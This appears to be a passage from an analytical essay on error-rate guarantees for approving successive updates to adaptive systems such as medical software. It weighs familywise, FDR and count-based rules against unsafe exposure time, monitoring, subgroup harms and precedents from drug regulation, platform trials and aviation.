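None of these experiments compares all three lifetime guarantees on the same sequence of policy updates. Feng and colleagues compare a limit on the count with a limit on a ratio, but do not test a lifetime familywise rule. Wu and colleagues compare familywise control with a constant level, but do not test a rule whose budget grows with approvals. Robertson and colleagues compare familywise spending with FDR procedures on hypotheses that do not depend on earlier decisions.

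A direct comparison would use the same starting policy, learning algorithm, amount of test data and definition of "unsafe" for every rule. The policies each rule approved would then determine which candidates it tested later. The FDR rule would have to remain valid under this dependence, as e-LORD does, but e-LORD has less power than the procedures in the long streams above. The count rule would need a budget well above 0.05 to differ from the familywise rule.

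The experiment would also have to vary the size of the gains and the number of updates. According to the power table, the rules should barely differ over 20 updates with gains of 6 standard errors, but should differ greatly over hundreds of updates with gains of 2 or 3 standard errors, unless the learning algorithm can carry the rejected gains into its later proposals.

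## What deployers and affected people need from the guarantee

The lifetime metrics all depend on the number of unsafe approvals and the total number of approvals. Neither number reflects how long an unsafe policy stays in use, how many people it reaches, how much it harms them, or whether the operator can withdraw it. *Algorithm Change Protocols in the Regulation of Adaptive Machine Learning–Based Medical Devices* (Gilbert, Fenech and colleagues, 2021) reports that hundreds of US hospitals were using the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts sepsis, when outside researchers found that it was poor at identifying the onset of the condition. A count of unsafe approvals would give this program the same weight as a bad update that one clinic used for a week.

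### How long an unsafe policy stays in use

A lax rule tests each of the 100 candidates in the stream at the 5 percent level. A strict rule uses the same data but divides a 5 percent budget equally among the candidates, so it tests each one at the 0.05 percent level. A policy is unsafe if it falls below a fixed floor, and an error lasts until the next approved policy replaces the unsafe one.

Under the lax rule, half of all rounds end in an approval, so an unsafe policy stays in use for about 2 rounds. The 2 expected errors produce about 4 unsafe rounds. Under the strict rule, about 13 percent of rounds end in an approval, so an unsafe policy stays in use for about 8 rounds. The 0.02 expected errors produce about 0.16 unsafe rounds.

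This is only an illustration, and it ignores the small chance that the next approval is also unsafe. The strict rule reduces errors 100-fold but unsafe time only 25-fold, because strict tests also delay the policy that would have replaced the unsafe one. They delay improvements too, raising the average wait for a safe approval from 2 rounds to about 8.

If "unsafe" means worse than the incumbent, the next approval may not end the error, for the reasons given in the persistence argument.

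Monitoring changes these figures. Suppose that at the end of each round the operator has a 50 percent chance of noticing an unsafe policy and restoring the previous version, which was safe.

| | Lax rule | Strict rule |
|---|---|---|
| Expected unsafe approvals | 2 | 0.02 |
| Unsafe rounds without monitoring | 4 | 0.16 |
| Unsafe rounds if monitoring has a 50% chance of ending an error each round | 2.7 | 0.04 |
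| Unsafe rounds if monitoring ends every error after one round | 2 | 0.02 |

Monitoring removes a third of the unsafe time under the lax rule and more than three quarters under the strict rule, where errors would last longer without it. If monitoring ends every error after one round, the number of unsafe rounds equals the number of unsafe approvals, so the expected number of unsafe approvals exactly measures expected unsafe time.

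Real monitoring can be much slower than this. Gilbert and colleagues write that after a medical device changes, the usual follow-up studies take months to years to gather data on enough patients. With monthly rounds, the lax rule would typically replace an unsafe policy long before such a study could identify it. The study would also be hard to interpret, since its patients would have been exposed to several versions. Monitors also sometimes raise false alarms, and the operator then loses whatever the withdrawn policy had gained.

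Some harms don't depend on how long a policy is in use. If an unsafe policy leaks every patient's records on its first day, withdrawing it on the second day doesn't help, so the operator can only try to prevent its approval. But if a policy gives each patient slightly too little of a drug, the harm grows with every round, and replacing the policy quickly can prevent most of it.

An operator can also limit how bad an unsafe policy can be. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) proposed a version of this for medical software in its 2021 action plan. As Gilbert and colleagues explain, the manufacturer would specify in advance what kinds of changes it may make to the software and how it will make and check them. Changes outside those limits would still need an ordinary review. For example, a dosing policy might be barred from setting a dose more than 10 percent away from the current guideline.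 This limit would hold even after a wrong approval, whereas an error metric doesn't measure what happens after one.

### How many people one error reaches

Systems that keep learning can differ between places as well as over time. In *Diachronic and synchronic variation in the performance of adaptive machine learning systems*, Hatherley and Sparrow (2022) point out that if each hospital's copy of a medical system learns from that hospital's own patients, the copies will diverge. The same patient data could then lead to different outputs at two hospitals.

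Suppose 50 hospitals share a single system with an allowance of 0.02 expected unsafe approvals a year. The chance of an unsafe approval in any year is at most 2 percent, but an unsafe approval would affect all 50 hospitals. If each hospital instead has its own copy with the same allowance, together they can expect up to one unsafe approval a year, and if the errors are independent, the chance of at least one is up to 64 percent. A patient at any one hospital faces the same 2 percent limit in both cases.

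A manufacturer may want to limit the risk across all the copies. Hatherley and Sparrow warn that the more copies there are, the likelier it is that one will go catastrophically wrong and undermine support for the rest. A manufacturer with this worry needs a familywise guarantee that covers every copy, which would give each one a fiftieth of the budget. The patients have less reason to want this. It lowers their risk of an unsafe update but slows the improvement of their own hospital's copy, mainly to protect the product's reputation.

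*Federated learning* avoids the divergence by training one shared model on all the hospitals' data without moving the data. But Hatherley and Sparrow cite evidence that a single model for different groups may be best only for the largest group, or for none of them. They conclude that preventing variation between sites can mean putting the health of dominant groups ahead of that of marginalized ones.

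The same problem arises within a single hospital when the safety requirement is an average. If an update improves results by 2 points for 90 percent of patients and worsens them by 10 points for the rest, the average rises by 0.8 points. Approving the update is correct by the usual definition, so it would not raise any of the error metrics. Hatherley and Sparrow describe a real system that learned to rate pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because of a misleading pattern in its training data. Following these ratings would have put those patients in serious danger.

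Feng and colleagues suggest requiring the software to reach a minimum accuracy in each subgroup. Like the comparisons against every earlier version, this uses no extra error budget. *A platform trial in practice* applies the same principle to a leukaemia treatment that had to beat two different comparison treatments. But the extra tests reduce power. If a safe candidate has an 80 percent chance of passing in each of five groups, and the results are independent, it passes all five tests only 33 percent of the time. A group that makes up a tenth of the patients supplies a tenth of the data, so its test takes ten times as long as a test on all patients to reach the same precision.

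### What a lifetime figure means for one person

Suppose a patient has one operation, in a randomly chosen round of the 100-candidate stream. Under the lax rule without monitoring, about 4 of the 100 rounds are unsafe, so the chance that an unsafe policy guides the operation is about 4 percent. Under the strict rule, that chance is about 0.16 percent. The lax rule's familywise error rate (FWER) of 87 percent greatly overstates this patient's risk.

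Somebody who wears an automatic insulin pump throughout the 100 rounds has an 87 percent chance of encountering at least one unsafe policy under the lax rule and about a 2 percent chance under the strict rule. A guarantee for the system's whole life is therefore most relevant to people who depend on the system for much of that time.

A lifetime share of unsafe approvals is even less informative to a person who uses the system once. If a system approves 80 policies in 20 years and three are unsafe, the unsafe share is below 4 percent. But if all three were among the four policies approved in one year, a patient treated that year was probably treated by an unsafe policy, even though all 76 policies approved in other years were safe. A limit that applies to every one-year window, like the windowed budgets of Feng and colleagues, at least covers the year of the patient's treatment.

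Patients may also need to know which version they are getting. Hatherley and Sparrow think that software which only advises a doctor will rarely affect informed consent. But when an adaptive system helps to deliver the treatment, as in robotic surgery, a patient who returns after some time may face different risks than on the first visit. General information about the treatment may then not be enough, and manufacturers may be unable to state the risks of a particular version. A lifetime guarantee doesn't provide this information, because it describes a long series of approvals. It would help the patient more to know when the operator approved the current version, how strict the test was and how the version has performed since.

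### When average performance is enough

A single bad update does much less harm to the operator of a website. Robertson and colleagues report in their review that many technology companies run tens of thousands of randomized experiments a year to compare versions of their products. A false positive replaces the current version with one that is no better, or somewhat worse. With 20,000 such tests a year, a yearly familywise limit of 5 percent would leave each test a level of 0.00025 percent. The company would then miss many small improvements to avoid mistakes that it could reverse the same day.

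Such a company may care most about what Feng and colleagues call *cumulative utility*, the average performance of whichever version is in use over the whole run. Bad approvals and slow improvement both lower it, and a bad version lowers it more the longer it stays in use. Feng and colleagues note that no single procedure can maximize it for every developer, since a developer may propose anything. Because it is an average, good months can offset a bad one, which is acceptable if a bad month can do no worse than annoy some visitors.

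### Expected harm and the losses it requires

An operator could try to account for everything the metrics omit by minimizing *expected harm*. For each possible unsafe approval, the operator multiplies its probability by the time the policy would stay in use, the number of people it would reach and the harm to each person per round. The operator then sums these products and adds the benefits people lose while better policies wait for approval.

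Which of the two rules is better for the 100-candidate stream depends heavily on the assumptions about benefit and harm. Suppose only one improvement is available, worth one unit per round, and every safe candidate provides it. The strict rule delays that improvement by about 5.8 rounds and prevents about 3.8 unsafe rounds, so it is better if an unsafe round does more than about 1.5 units of harm.

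Now suppose that improvements build on one another, so that each safe approval adds another unit per round for the rest of the stream. Over 100 rounds, the lax rule gains about 2,420 units and the strict rule about 640. The strict rule is better only if an unsafe round does more than about 465 units of harm. The lax rule is therefore better for an operator who estimates the harm at 100 units, and the strict rule for one who estimates it at 1,000. Estimates for a rare accident that nobody has yet observed could easily differ by more than these two do.

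The operator also has to decide whose losses to count. A manufacturer that considers only refunds and lawsuits will count an unsafe round as a smaller loss than its patients would. *Online error rate control for platform trials* (Robertson, Wason and colleagues, 2023) reports errors and power separately because combining them would have required relative weights for the two kinds of mistake, and these weights differ between the parties involved.

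The counting metrics require only a definition of "unsafe" and a valid test, not estimates of harm, so outsiders can check them more easily. But the operator still makes a judgment about losses when choosing a limit of 5 percent instead of 1 percent, or when limiting the share of deployments that are unsafe instead of the probability of any unsafe deployment. A rough estimate of expected harm makes that judgment explicit, even if the estimate is too uncertain to set the test levels.

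### What drug regulation actually controls

Drug regulation provides little support for a lifetime familywise guarantee, although it is an obvious precedent for strict error control. A confirmatory trial, which provides the main evidence for approving a drug, must usually control familywise error, according to *Online Control of the Family-wise Error Rate (FWER) for Multi-stage Platform Trials* (Yao, Robertson and Jaki, 2026). *Statistical Principles for Platform Trials* (Cui, Ouyang and colleagues, 2023) explains why. One trial may examine several doses and outcomes, and a single false result can lead regulators to approve an ineffective drug or allow a false claim on its label.

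Each new trial gets a fresh error allowance. Cui and colleagues calculate that if each trial has a 5 percent limit, regulators will on average wrongly approve at most five of every 100 ineffective drugs, even if the errors are related. The equivalent for policies is to test every candidate at the 5 percent level, as under the lax rule. This puts no useful limit on the chance of an error over a long series. The precedent supports familywise control only over the several comparisons used to decide on one candidate.

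Drug approval is often stricter than a 5 percent error rate. Wason and Robertson (2020), in *Controlling type I error rates in multi-arm clinical trials*, note that the FDA has traditionally required at least two successful confirmatory trials, although 37 percent of its approvals from 2005 to 2012 relied on only one. If an ineffective drug has a 2.5 percent chance of passing each of two independent trials, it has a 0.0625 percent chance of passing both, which is close to the level the strict rule gives each of its 100 tests.

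The analogy also fails in ways that make a fresh allowance riskier for policies than for drugs. Confirmatory trials are slow and expensive, so a company can't resubmit an ineffective drug every week until it passes. Software, as Feng and colleagues point out, is fast and easy to update. A new drug usually joins the existing treatments, whereas a new policy replaces the incumbent for everyone. Cui and colleagues assume that errors are related only within the same group of trials, so the proportion of ineffective drugs approved settles near its average in the long run. In a policy loop, an approval can influence every later candidate, so the proportion may never settle. However, an operator can restore an old policy far more quickly than a regulator can get a drug off the market.

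### The dispute over platform trials

A *platform trial* is a closer match to a policy loop. It tests several treatments under one protocol, and researchers can add new ones at any time, so nobody knows in advance how many there will be. The treatments usually share a control group. Statisticians disagree about whether the whole platform should have one error allowance or each treatment should have its own.

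Some clinical trials have given each treatment its own error rate. *Statistical consideration when adding new arms to ongoing clinical trials* cites the STAMPEDE prostate cancer trial, where treatments added later could have the same error rate as the first ones. It considers this legitimate if each comparison is a separate investigation. *A platform trial in practice* explains that the FLAIR leukaemia trial made no familywise adjustment for two drug combinations because an error about one would not support the same claim as an error about the other.

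By this reasoning, an operator who advertises that every update has improved the software needs a lifetime familywise guarantee, because a single error makes the advertisement false. An operator who makes a separate claim about each update does not need this guarantee.

Wason and Robertson recommend controlling the false discovery rate (FDR) as a compromise for trials that test several distinct treatments. They argue that society already tolerates some ineffective treatments among those that doctors recommend, since nobody limits the chance of an error across all the trials of a disease, and that the aim should be to keep the proportion low. They simulated trials of three, five and ten treatments, in which each effective treatment had a 90 percent chance of passing an uncorrected test. The FDR and familywise procedures gave almost equally trustworthy recommendations when few treatments worked,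 but the FDR procedure wrongly dismissed fewer effective treatments when most of them worked. With only three treatments, the procedures barely differed.

Cui and colleagues object that this would change the policy on drug approval. Suppose a platform tests one drug that is certain to pass and one that does not work. Regulators could test the ineffective drug at the 10 percent level and still keep the FDR at 5 percent, because a false approval would be only one of two approvals. In a long series of such platforms, they would approve ten of every 100 ineffective drugs instead of five. Cui and colleagues found nothing in US drug law that relaxes the protection against ineffective drugs when companies produce a larger number of effective ones, and they think statisticians alone should not decide on such a change. They also worry that a company could add an effective but unprofitable drug to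 a trial to ease approval of a profitable one that works less well.

The manipulation they describe is similar to padding the record with trivial updates. Their other objection is about fairness, and how strong it is depends on who uses the system. Patients who take an ineffective drug are generally not the ones who benefit from an effective one. But someone who wears the same insulin pump for ten years gets both its good and its bad updates, so it makes some sense to offset the bad against the good. It makes less sense for a hospital's surgical robot, which may treat each patient only once.

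Robertson and colleagues (2023) note that a company may have little reason to join a platform that corrects for other companies' drugs, because it can run its own trial without that correction. Similarly, a manufacturer that has nearly used up its lifetime error budget could relaunch its software under a new name and claim a new budget. A lifetime guarantee must therefore state what counts as the same system.

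The shared control group is another parallel with policy tests. If the control patients happen to do unusually badly, every treatment looks better than it is. *Platform Trials* (2023) finds that false positives then cluster. The same happens when one faulty simulator is used to evaluate every candidate policy. Cui and colleagues calculate that, for 20 ineffective treatments, a correlation of 0.5 between the comparisons raises the standard deviation of the number of errors from 0.97 to 2.15.

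Cui and colleagues therefore recommend recalculating each platform's error rate based on how its control group actually performed. Similarly, if many candidates in a row beat the incumbent, a policy operator can measure the incumbent again on new data before approving any more.

The rules and methods for platform trials are still developing. In June 2026, the FDA issued a revised draft of its guidance on trials that share a protocol. Yao and colleagues have proposed a procedure for controlling familywise error when treatments can join at any time and each is examined at several stages. But their proof requires conditions that hold when the treatments' results are independent and may fail when treatments share a control group. Policy loops often violate the same conditions.

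### Failure rates per hour

Aviation engineers limit dangerous failures per hour of operation and set lower limits for worse failures. The customary limit for a catastrophic failure of an airliner system is about one per billion flight hours. Functional safety, the engineering of control systems whose failure could hurt people, uses similar rates.

A rate per hour accounts for how long an unsafe policy stays in use. Suppose an unsafe driving policy has a serious accident every 1,000 hours on average, and a safe one every million hours. Under the lax rule without monitoring, unsafe policies do 4 percent of the driving, which gives about 41 serious accidents per million hours, compared with about 2.6 under the strict rule. The operator could also meet a limit on accidents by finding unsafe policies sooner, which would not lower any of the counts of unsafe approvals.

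This precedent supports stricter limits for worse outcomes and longer exposure, but it doesn't show how to verify those limits for a learned policy. Engineers can estimate a machine's failure rate partly from the known failure rates of its components, whereas a newly trained policy has no comparable record. Testing alone would require about 3 billion failure-free hours to show, with 95 percent confidence, that the failure rate is below one in a billion per hour. Because an hourly rate is also an average, a system can meet its lifetime limit despite one very dangerous month.

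### The harm of withholding a better policy

Rejecting a better policy also harms people, and the lifetime metrics don't count this harm. In the 100-candidate stream, the lax rule rejects about 50 candidates, 12 of which meet the safety requirement. The strict rule rejects about 87, and 47 of those, more than half, meet it.

In their 2023 reanalysis of the seven STAMPEDE survival comparisons, Robertson and colleagues found that three treatments pass an uncorrected test at the 2.5 percent level. If the trial instead divides that 2.5 percent equally among 20 planned tests, only abiraterone passes, and docetaxel, with a p-value of 0.006, does not. If docetaxel does prolong life, the correction would have kept an effective treatment from patients. Robertson and colleagues add that finding a treatment that works is urgent in an outbreak of a new disease.

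Ordinary regulation can cause similar delays. Gilbert and colleagues write that a full reassessment of changed medical software generally takes many months, and argue that faster approval would benefit patients. They also want regulators to stay closely involved in monitoring the software in use. Hatherley and Sparrow share critics' concerns that the FDA's proposal gives little detail about how this monitoring would work and even suggests that manufacturers could do it themselves. If they did, faster approval would make patients depend on the company that gains from each update.

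The best argument for strict control is that an operator can shorten the delay it causes by collecting more data, but cannot undo a death. In the meantime, people under the incumbent policy keep the level of care they already have. This argument is strong when the incumbent works well, but much weaker when it is failing the people it serves. If a sepsis program misses many cases, keeping it for another year also puts patients at risk.

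Operators can reduce the conflict by testing policies in stages, as drug developers do with treatments. Wason and Robertson consider the FDR better suited to mid-stage trials, because the treatments that pass will face another trial with strict familywise control before doctors use them widely. An operator can release a policy to a small group after a lax test, and to everyone else only after a strict one. If the group contains 5 percent of the users, the 4 unsafe rounds under the lax rule do as much harm as 0.2 unsafe rounds for the whole population. Errors under the strict rule add to that harm, but its tests can use data from the small group.

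The small group of people who receive early releases bears most of the risk, although they also get the improvements first. If the operator always chooses the same hospital for early releases, its patients will be exposed to far more unsafe policies than patients elsewhere, even if the figures for the whole system are good. Rotating early releases among hospitals spreads the risk. Patients should also be able to decline to have a new policy guide their treatment.
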